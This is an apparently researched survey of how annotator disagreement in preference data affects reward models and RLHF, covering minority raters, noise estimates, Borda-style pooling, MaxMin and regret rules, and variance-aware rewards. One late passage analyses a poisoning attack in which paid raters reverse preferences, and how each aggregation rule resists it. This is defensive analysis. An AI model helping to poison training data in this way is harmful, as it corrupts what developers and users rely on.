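*VariErr NLI* (2024) collected raters' reasons rather than inferring them. Its annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each label. In a second round, they judged whether their own and each other's explanations made sense. These judgments can separate a defensible minority view from a mistake. In one example, an annotator chose "contradiction" but did not endorse their own explanation in the second round. The label counted as an error, even though the other annotators had accepted the explanation.

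An analyst could do the same with a sample of the thirty dissenters. If they stand by their reasons, and majority raters find those reasons sensible without sharing them, the class looks much more like a real group. If their reasons fit a different task, that would suggest they misread the instructions. The check is slow, as each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second for 500 items, or about five minutes per item in total. *EVADE* (2025) uses language models to write and check the explanations. That should take less annotator time, but a model's plausible reason for a choice is not evidence that the rater had that reason.

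Even raters' own explanations may be unreliable. Raters in Wu's experiment rarely noticed when their choices were secretly swapped, so some people may sincerely explain a choice they never made.

### Dissent that the question produces

Raters can have stable, sincere reasons for their answers and still interpret the question differently than the analyst intended. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of the word "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on. Each rater would answer consistently if asked again, and a latent-class model could find three classes. But if the developer intended only one of these meanings, the remedy is to clarify the instructions rather than train three reward models.

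Other answers depend on timing or wording. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in PRISM in which the same person had scored nearly identical material twice. In 20% of them, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?"

Coders classified 44 cases in which exact repeats received inconsistent scores. They judged that 25 reflected no real preference, 14 a preference formed on the spot, 4 confusion about the task, and 1 a real but unsettled view. These proportions don't show how common each problem is, because the sample contains only inconsistent cases. The coders also assumed that nobody could have a real preference about a routine greeting, which largely determined how they classified the cases involving greetings.

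The paper's most striking figure, that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs, is less reliable because it appears to come from about 44,000 pairs with similar prompts but not necessarily similar answers. A consistent rater should still give different scores to a good answer and a bad answer to the same prompt.

Ghafouri and colleagues studied wording using PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. On three pairs of prompts that a researcher considered equivalent, 17% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points. Two requests for ways to defeat a nuclear reactor's safety systems had average ratings of 80 and 65, and one person rated them 100 and 0. If half of a panel had seen one version and half the other, this 15-point difference could easily have looked like two groups with different attitudes to risk. Three pairs are a small sample,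 and some raters may have seen a real difference between the prompts. Still, an analyst should check whether members of different classes saw different wordings.

The same paper shows how a filter for inconsistency can remove a real group. Keeping only the more consistent raters raised harm ratings, and the researchers report that it changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The filter compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across random sets of prompts, rather than checking answers to repeated questions. Someone who carefully separates harmless privacy questions from dangerous ones would look inconsistent by this measure. Raters whom the filter would remove also tended to give lower harm ratings (a correlation of −0.65), so it may have excluded a lenient minority with considered views. The paper leaves open whether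 such filtering improves reward models.

Demographic, political and psychological measures explained almost none of the inconsistency, so screening raters by background would have removed little of it. Inattention didn't fully explain it either, because inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks.

### When several answers are acceptable

Forcing raters to choose can also make them appear to disagree. Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysian participants whether each of three chatbot answers was acceptable, without making them pick a favourite. Three participants judged the answers to each of 107 prompts. Participants accepted more than one answer in 70% of cases, and a majority accepted at least two on 79% of prompts.

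Keeping only the most accepted answer to each prompt hides much of this support. Majorities accepted the answer in position A on 79 prompts and the answer in position C on 73, but A was kept on 57 prompts and C on only 14. Part of A's lead may come from how the researchers broke ties, since 44 prompts had no single most accepted answer.

Participants accepted 65% of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had at least two answers with majority support, so the 79% figure doesn't show that participants agreed about which answers were good. Their written reasons are better evidence. On a question about a village proverb, for example, all three participants accepted an answer with practical advice. Two also accepted another because it explained the proverb as a gentle invitation rather than an insult.

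In a latent-class model, raters who find both answers acceptable add noise if they choose between them at random. If enough of them always take the shorter answer instead, they would form a class, even though none would mind receiving the longer one. Letting raters mark both answers as acceptable would show how much of the class depends on such cases.

### Noise rates near 50%

Some estimates suggest that bad labels are far more common than the taxonomy of chatbot disagreements implies. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, report these rates for public datasets:

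| Dataset | Source of labels | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

Pan and colleagues flagged suspect labels with Cleanlab, an open-source tool that looks for labels a classifier's predictions strongly contradict. They describe this step only briefly. Because the tool relies on those predictions, the estimate reflects how hard the labels are to predict, and careless raters are only one possible reason for that difficulty. Pan and colleagues also assume that each item has one true preference and define noise as any departure from it, so a sincere minority's labels count as noise. The method doesn't use information about who gave each label, so it can't check whether the flagged labels come from people with consistent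 preferences of their own.

The format of the data may explain part of the gap between 4% and 48%. HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two answers won, while for the other three datasets the researchers used separate scores for each answer. Their reward model takes one answer at a time, so if they handled HH-RLHF and SHP the same way, the classifier had to predict whether an answer won without information about the other answer. If only the seventy majority raters took part in the four-item example, a classifier given each item's overall win rate, but not its opponent, would still get 26% of the results wrong. Low rates don't prove that the labels are right either, since one language model's features may predict another's labels well, including its mistakes.

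To test their training method, Pan and colleagues treated the three datasets with low estimates as correct and flipped some of the labels. The method compares labels with predictions for similar answers and leaves out the share that fits worst. On HelpSteer, its mean squared error was 0.063, compared with 0.083 for ordinary training, which shows that it can resist artificial errors. On real data, it could also leave out the thirty dissenters, whose labels contradict those that most people give to similar answers. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when noise has a systematic pattern, but they don't consider patterns caused by sincere preferences.

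### Missing answers that look like dissent

A rater can also look like a dissenter because of how the dataset records missing answers. Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, examined three people's emotion labels for 1,677 short passages from Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. One annotator labelled only 184 passages. Across the whole book, this person's agreement with each of the other two was about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, but on the 184 labelled passages it was 0.39 with one and 0.38 with the other.

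The higher figures may partly reflect easier passages, since agreement between the other two annotators also rose on those passages, from 0.38 to 0.49. Öhman and colleagues say that their data can't separate the effect of missing labels from the effect of the choice of passages. Leaving out the sparse annotator made a trained classifier slightly worse on its main accuracy measure, so sparse labeling alone is not a good reason to discard an annotator.

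The same problem can arise in comparison data. Suppose a majority rater in the four-item example answers two of the 12 comparisons, and the database stores the other ten as ties. If the analyst counts each tie as half a win for both items, the rater's fitted reliability falls from 1 to about 0.12, close to a random clicker's. The database should therefore distinguish a skipped question from a tie and from "can't judge".

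Raters also differ in how they use the available options. In GoEmotions, a larger dataset with 82 raters, Öhman and colleagues compared each rater with others who had labelled the same texts. Some applied more labels than others. Even after accounting for that, raters differed in whether they combined particular emotions, such as anger and annoyance. In comparison data, a rater who often calls ties may just be reluctant to choose, so it would be better evidence of a latent class if the rater's other choices consistently leaned the same way.

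### Which checks to run first

An analyst can start with checks that use existing records and pay for new data only if the class survives them.

1. **Look at coverage and logs.** Separate skipped answers from ties, compare raters on the questions they share, and check response times, screen sides and question wording. This costs only the analyst's time.
2. **Compare class membership with background.** This is also cheap if the project already collected the information. Expertise and first language may be more useful than age or sex.
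3. **Repeat some questions.** Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, 500 repeats at $0.50 each add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is impossible for raters who give only 12 answers, so the analyst would have to pool the results by class.
4. **Vary the question.** Reword some items, swap the sides, and let raters mark both answers as acceptable. Ghafouri and colleagues put the total cost of repeats and rewording at 15% to 25% of the annotation budget.
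5. **Ask for reasons.** Interviews with 10 to 20 raters, drawn from both classes, may be enough to reveal a shared misreading. Written explanations for the whole dataset would cost far more.
6. **Recruit a fresh panel.** A full replication costs about as much as the original study. It should come last and use the corrected instructions and interface, so that it doesn't reproduce a fault the cheaper checks have already found.

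## What changes when disagreement is kept

After these checks, the analyst still has to train a reward model or a policy. The analyst can pool all 1,200 comparisons from the four-item example and fit one set of scores, drop the thirty dissenters and fit the other seventy raters, or fit two classes and decide how to combine them. The table shows what each approach gives with plenty of data. For the pooled fit, it lists each item's average win rate against the other three, which determines the ranking.

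| Item | Pooled: average win rate | Dissenters dropped: score | Classes kept: average score | Classes kept: lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.71 | 1.5 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.30 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.5 |
| D | 0.29 | −1.5 | −0.9 | −1.5 |

A is barely ahead of B when the analyst pools all the raters, and a full point ahead when the analyst drops the dissenters. If the analyst keeps the classes separate, A narrowly wins on average, but B wins if each item gets its score from the class that likes it least.

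### Pooling is a voting rule

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study hidden context, their term for anything that affects a rater's answers but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is. They prove that fitting one Bradley-Terry model to such data ranks items by Borda count, an item's average chance of beating the alternatives. In an election, the Borda rule gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower.

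The result follows from a property of the fit. At the best-fitting scores, each item's predicted win rate equals its observed win rate:

Σⱼ q(j) σ(u(i) − u(j)) = Σⱼ q(j) P(i beats j)

Here q(j) is the share of sampled items that are j, and an item paired with itself counts as half a win. The left side rises with u(i), so the item with the highest score also has the highest average win rate, which is the right side. Shirali and colleagues show that the same holds for DPO, where the counterpart to the score is the log of the ratio between the policy's probability of giving an answer and the original model's.

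Developers who train on pooled comparisons have therefore adopted a voting rule, whether or not they meant to. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe this as part of a wider pattern in which training objectives act as implicit rules for combining people's preferences.

Borda count gives little weight to how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which helps the majority slightly and hurts the students who need the money. In a numerical example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of people score answer A half a point above answer B, while the other 10% find A offensive and score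 it 10.5 points below B. A wins 56% of comparisons and ranks first, although its average score is lower.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooling ranks items by average score if the differences between raters act like random noise with the same distribution for every item. The four-item example doesn't meet this condition, but its pooled ranking still matches the ranking by average score.

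Borda count also rewards strategic voting. Suppose the thirty dissenters want B to win, so they pretend to like A least by swapping their scores for A and C. A's average win rate falls from 0.71 to 0.64 while B's stays at 0.70, so B wins. The majority could respond by pretending to dislike B.

### A ranking that depends on the sampling

Borda count averages over the alternatives, so its result depends on which alternatives raters saw. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of equal size and three answers.

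| Answer | First group's score | Second group's score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

Answers 1 and 2 are almost tied in direct comparisons, with answer 1 winning 49.8%. Answer 1 does better against answer 3, winning 57% of the time compared with 52% for answer 2. If answers 1 and 2 are sampled equally often, DPO ranks answer 2 first when answer 3 makes up 2% of the sampled answers but answer 1 first when it makes up 4%, with the switch at about 3.7%. The raters' preferences are the same in both cases, and collecting more data with the same sampling wouldn't help.

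This example relies on a near tie, but the effect can be larger. If both groups score answer 3 at 2 and all three answers are equally common, the Borda counts are 0.62 for answer 1 and 0.55 for answer 2. Without answer 3, which neither group likes best, answer 2 would have come first.

The ranking in the four-item example also depends on how items are sampled. B beats D more often than A does, so B would rank first if D made up more than about a third of the sampled items instead of a quarter.

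In another of their examples, three equally large groups judge summaries of different lengths.

| Summary | First group | Second group | Third group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average score, and the only group that likes it best prefers it by a single point. But it beats each of the others in 50.3% of comparisons, because each time two groups slightly prefer it and only one strongly prefers the alternative. DPO therefore ranks it first. The two groups with strong preferences each get a summary they score at 1, although each scores another available summary at 4.

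Shirali and colleagues tested how often sampling matters with realistic preferences by estimating scores for different groups from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136. In half of the cases, this required shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Borda count ranked the third of the four options first, while the average score was highest for "not at all likely". People were describing their own plans, not choosing an outcome for everyone, so the survey results show how easily the rankings can change but not that anyone would be harmed.

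### Whose preferences remain after removal

If the analyst drops the thirty dissenters, the fitted scores describe only the other seventy raters. This is the right estimate if the thirty were clicking at random, because only the seventy then expressed preferences. If the thirty were sincere, the scores are accurate for the seventy but not for all hundred raters. RE-PO down-weights raters instead of removing them, which shifts the estimate in the same direction but by less.

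A better fit after removing dissenters doesn't show whether they had different preferences or were clicking at random. With the thirty dissenters in the panel, a single Bradley-Terry model predicts 72% of answers correctly. Without them, it predicts 82%. Both figures would be the same if the thirty were random clickers. Keeping only the thirty dissenters would also raise accuracy to 82%, because any group that shares one set of scores is easier to predict on its own. Agreement between raters rises after removal for the same reason. An analyst can even raise accuracy to 100% by deleting every answer that contradicts the fitted ranking.

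Testing the filtered model on unfiltered data helps only if the analyst looks at each group separately. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (*MaxMin-RLHF*, 2024) trained a single reward model on data from two simulated groups and varied the groups' relative sizes.

| Ratio of majority to minority users | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
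| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

When the majority outnumbered the minority 10 to 1, the model was less accurate than a coin toss for the minority. A test set with the same ratio would hide this, because overall accuracy would be 69%, the same as with equal groups. Chakraborty and colleagues appear to have tested on equal numbers from each group, which lowered overall accuracy to 57% and revealed the problem. They kept every rater, so pooling alone can nearly erase a minority's preferences.

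In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in real feedback. They trained a small language model with DPO and measured how strongly it favoured the answers that raters had preferred. Education groups with few raters tended to score below average on this measure in both PRISM and another dataset, and averaging over all comparisons hid the gap.

Their own method, MixDPO, treats preference strength as a random quantity and learns its distribution. On PRISM, it improved the average across groups without lowering the average across comparisons. But strength is always positive in MixDPO, so, like a positive reliability parameter, it can't represent the dissenters in the example, who disagree about which item is better.

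### Four ways to use the classes

An analyst who keeps the classes can average their scores, protect the class that does worst, limit each class's loss compared with its own ideal policy, or train a separate policy for each class. Components like those in MiCRo and PrefMoE can't simply replace classes here, because they don't represent groups of raters.

Shirali and colleagues suggest relabeling the comparisons with the average of the class rewards before running DPO. Unlike pooling, averaging lets the analyst change the weights to match the people who will use the system. If half of the users share the dissenters' preferences, the average scores become 0.5 for A and 1.0 for B, and B wins. To change the weights, the analyst needs an estimate of who the users are but no new comparisons.

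Shirali and colleagues tested another way to recover the average, the loss that uses only unanimous answers. They simulated three types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. A reward model trained in the ordinary way ordered 89.6% of test pairs as the true average would, and training on unanimous labels raised this to 93.9%. For DPO, the share rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. They created the training data by redrawing each pair's labels until all three types agreed, which a project with real raters can't do.

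**Protecting the worst-off class.** Chakraborty and colleagues' method, MaxMin-RLHF, learns one reward model per class with a version of EM that assigns each user entirely to one class. Policy training then goes through these steps:

1. Estimate the current policy's average reward for each class.
2. Find the class with the lowest average.
3. Update the policy to raise that class's reward, with a penalty for moving far from the original model.
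4. Return to step 1.

In a small experiment with GPT-2, 80% of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews. MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short, so the two groups' preferences were compatible in this case.

A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 playing users from two groups with different preferences. The method sorted all the users correctly after four rounds. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's on 50 prompts. For one pair of groups, MaxMin-RLHF won 57.5% of comparisons by one group's standard and 60.0% by the other's. Training on a single reward gave 56.0% and 52.0% with equal numbers of users from each group, and 55.1% and 45.1% with a 10 to 1 ratio. MaxMin-RLHF seems to have had equal numbers too, so 52.0% is a fairer comparison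 than 45.1%. For the other two pairs of groups, the corresponding advantage was 2 to 3 points, which chance could easily produce with 50 prompts.

Chidambaram and colleagues instead try to limit the highest regret of any class. A class's regret is the reward it loses by getting a shared policy rather than the one trained for it alone. EM-DPO first trains a policy for each class. A second procedure then trains one shared policy on everyone's comparisons, starting with equal weight on each class. After each round, it gives more weight to raters in the classes with the highest regret.

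They tested this with simulated raters based on opinion polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. The highest regret in any country was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO and 3.54 for picking one of the four class policies at random. Mexico had the highest regret under all three methods, although it supplied 30% of the raters and Britain only 15%, so the worst-served group isn't always the smallest. On the personality data, the highest regret fell less, from 4.14 with ordinary DPO to 3.44.

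**One policy per class.** Separate policies avoid the compromise but require more training and testing. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) considers powered exoskeletons, which US regulators treat as medical devices. A company can't validate a different policy for every wearer, but it may be able to validate a few. The paper's method lets the company choose the number of classes. To keep small classes stable, it counts every user's labels slightly towards the other classes. In simulated walking and running tasks with few, noisy labels per user, the resulting policies beat both a shared policy and individual ones on three measures of overall welfare.

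Someone still has to decide which policy a new user gets, and in the four-item example, a single choice between A and B does not provide enough information to decide.

### Can the worst-off class be identified?

Comparisons determine each class's scores only up to an added constant, so Shirali and colleagues argue that a sound way of combining the scores must rank answers the same way whichever constants the analyst picks. They prove that, under mild conditions, a weighted sum is the only method that meets this requirement while scoring each answer using only the classes' scores for that answer. They consider equal weight for every person the natural choice.

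Their summary example shows the problem with the worst-off rule. With the scores in the table, the rule picks the medium summary, which gives every group 1. Any mixture that includes the short or long summary gives the third group a lower average. If we add 10 to all of the third group's scores, that group makes the same choices but is never the worst off. The rule then picks an even mixture of short and long summaries, which gives the other two groups an average of 2 each.

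Regret does not have this weakness, because the constant appears in both rewards being compared and cancels. The rule that minimises the worst regret picks the even mixture in both cases. This rule falls outside the proof because it depends on each class's best available policy as well as the class's score for the answer in question. The conclusion that only weighted sums are well defined therefore does not apply to every way of protecting a minority.

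Averaging and regret both require the classes' scores to share a common unit. A class that answers more consistently has more widely spaced scores and so has more influence on the result, whether its members care more or just read more carefully.

The argument for protecting the worst-off class is moral. Chakraborty and colleagues take it from the egalitarian principle in social choice theory, that society should make its least well-off members as well off as possible. They also prove a lower bound on how far a policy trained on a single reward falls short for a group, which rises as the group's share shrinks and as its preferences become more distinctive. An average that weights everyone equally has a similar problem. If the dissenters were 5% of the panel, A would lead B by 0.85 points on average, but each dissenter would still lose 2 points. Shirali and colleagues accept that choosing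 the rule is a social question and that a policymaker may want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

*MPO (2025)* shows that the worst-off rule is itself a weighted average, with weights that minimise the best result any policy can achieve. In the four-item example, these weights are two thirds for the majority and one third for the dissenters, close to their actual shares of 70% and 30%. A and B then tie, and the rule uses B two thirds of the time and A one third, which gives both classes an average of 0.83. But the weights don't depend on class size, so the dissenters would get a weight of one third even if they were 1% of the panel.

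If raters also say whether each answer is good or bad on its own, as users do in Kim and colleagues' method, their judgments can settle the constant by giving the zero point a meaning. This works only if raters in different classes mean the same thing by "good".

### Disagreement as variance

An analyst can also keep disagreement without dividing raters into classes. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, give each answer a mean reward r and a standard deviation s, which is larger when people disagree more about the answer. The chance that answer 1 beats answer 2 is

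Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Comparisons alone don't determine r and s, because adding a constant to every r, or multiplying every r and s by the same positive number, leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

Their remedy is to add two "anchor" labels for individual answers, which record whether the answer is better than a low threshold and a high one. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If an answer passes the low one 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time, the low threshold is one standard deviation below the mean and the high one is at the mean, so the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 2. An answer that passes the low threshold 98% of the time and the high one 50% of the time has the same mean but a standard deviation of 1.

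Fang and colleagues train on the anchor labels and the share of raters who preferred each answer. They report better reward models and policies than the alternatives on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The gains may not all come from measuring disagreement better. Shifting or rescaling the rewards doesn't change which of two answers ranks higher, but the anchor labels add information about quality because they came from other reward models or language-model judges. A single judge's score is also weak evidence of how much people differ.

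The variance can still make a policy more cautious. In the four-item example, A has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation across raters of 0.92, while B has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.46. A policy that subtracts even a quarter of the standard deviation from the mean chooses B. Siththaranjan and colleagues, whose earlier model also predicts a distribution of rewards, tested this kind of caution on data that combined ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of prompts designed to defeat a chatbot's safeguards. Ranking answers by the low end of the predicted distribution reduced this to 13%, and accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

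However, the variance of each answer doesn't show who disagrees or whether the same people disagree each time. The model treats the scores of two answers as independent, but a dissenter who scores A low also scores D high. The variance of the difference between A and D across raters is 3.36, while their separate variances add up to only 1.68. For A and C, the variance of the difference is 0.21 and the sum is 1.05. Random clickers also add variance, so a cautious policy may avoid an answer because some raters didn't read it.

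### What each mistake costs

An analyst who treats a sincere minority as noise removes its preferences from the data. If the policy always gives A, each dissenter gets 2 points less than they would from B, and the filtered data do not show this loss.

Treating an attack as a minority can be worse. Suppose the panel has no dissenters, but someone pays five of the hundred raters to reverse the majority's preferences. With 12 answers each, five raters may be enough for BIC to favour giving them their own class. Pooling and averaging would still put A first. Under the worst-off rule, however, any policy that is good for the other 95 raters is equally bad for the attackers' class, so the best compromise gives both classes an average score of 0, which the 95 would also get if the policy picked items at random. Minimising the worst regret gives the same result.

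Random clickers affect the two rules differently. They score all responses equally, so they have no regret under any policy and don't influence the regret rule. Under the worst-off rule, their score is 0 for every policy. Once the majority's average is above 0, the clickers are the worst-off class, and improving the policy further doesn't raise the score that the rule maximizes.

Averaging limits an attack because it weights the attackers' scores by their share of the panel. A class with 5% of the raters would have to score B 19 points above A to put B ahead. But perfectly consistent attackers can get very large fitted scores, so the analyst should cap the scores or use a prior. Under the worst-off and regret rules, a minimum class size would force an attacker to recruit more raters, but it would also exclude small sincere groups.

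The next table compares three policies on the original panel. Dropping the dissenters gives everyone A. Minimising the worst regret gives A one third of the time and B two thirds. Using separate policies gives A to the majority and B to the dissenters. For matters of taste, the table shows the largest average loss in any genuine group. For factual questions, it shows how often users get the wrong answer, assuming 70% share the majority's view and 30% share the dissenters'.

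| Situation | Drop dissenters | One compromise policy | One policy per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste, dissenters sincere | 2.00 points | 0.67 points | 0 |
| Taste, dissenters paid | 0 | 0.67 points | 0 |
| A is correct | 0% wrong | 67% wrong | 30% wrong |
| B is correct | 100% wrong | 33% wrong | 70% wrong |

On matters of taste, separate policies do best if the analyst has the resources for them and can tell which users belong to which class. If there can be only one policy, the choice depends on the probability that the dissenters are sincere. The expected loss from dropping them is 2 points times that probability. The compromise loses 0.67 points whether or not they are sincere, so it is better when the probability is above one third.

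The threshold changes with the stakes. If the paid raters are promoting something dangerous, and giving them influence would do 20 points of harm instead of 0.67, the analyst should keep the dissenters only if they are at least 94% likely to be sincere. Siththaranjan and colleagues make a similar point about pooling. Pooling neglects how strongly people feel, which harms the low-income students in their example, but a system that catered to people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

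When a question has a correct answer, raters' accuracy matters much more than their sincerity. Always giving the answer more likely to be correct produces fewer errors than any compromise between A and B. Separate policies would give each group the answer it already believes. The dissenters' answers are still useful as evidence, and if only the thirty are specialists, B may well be the better answer for everyone.
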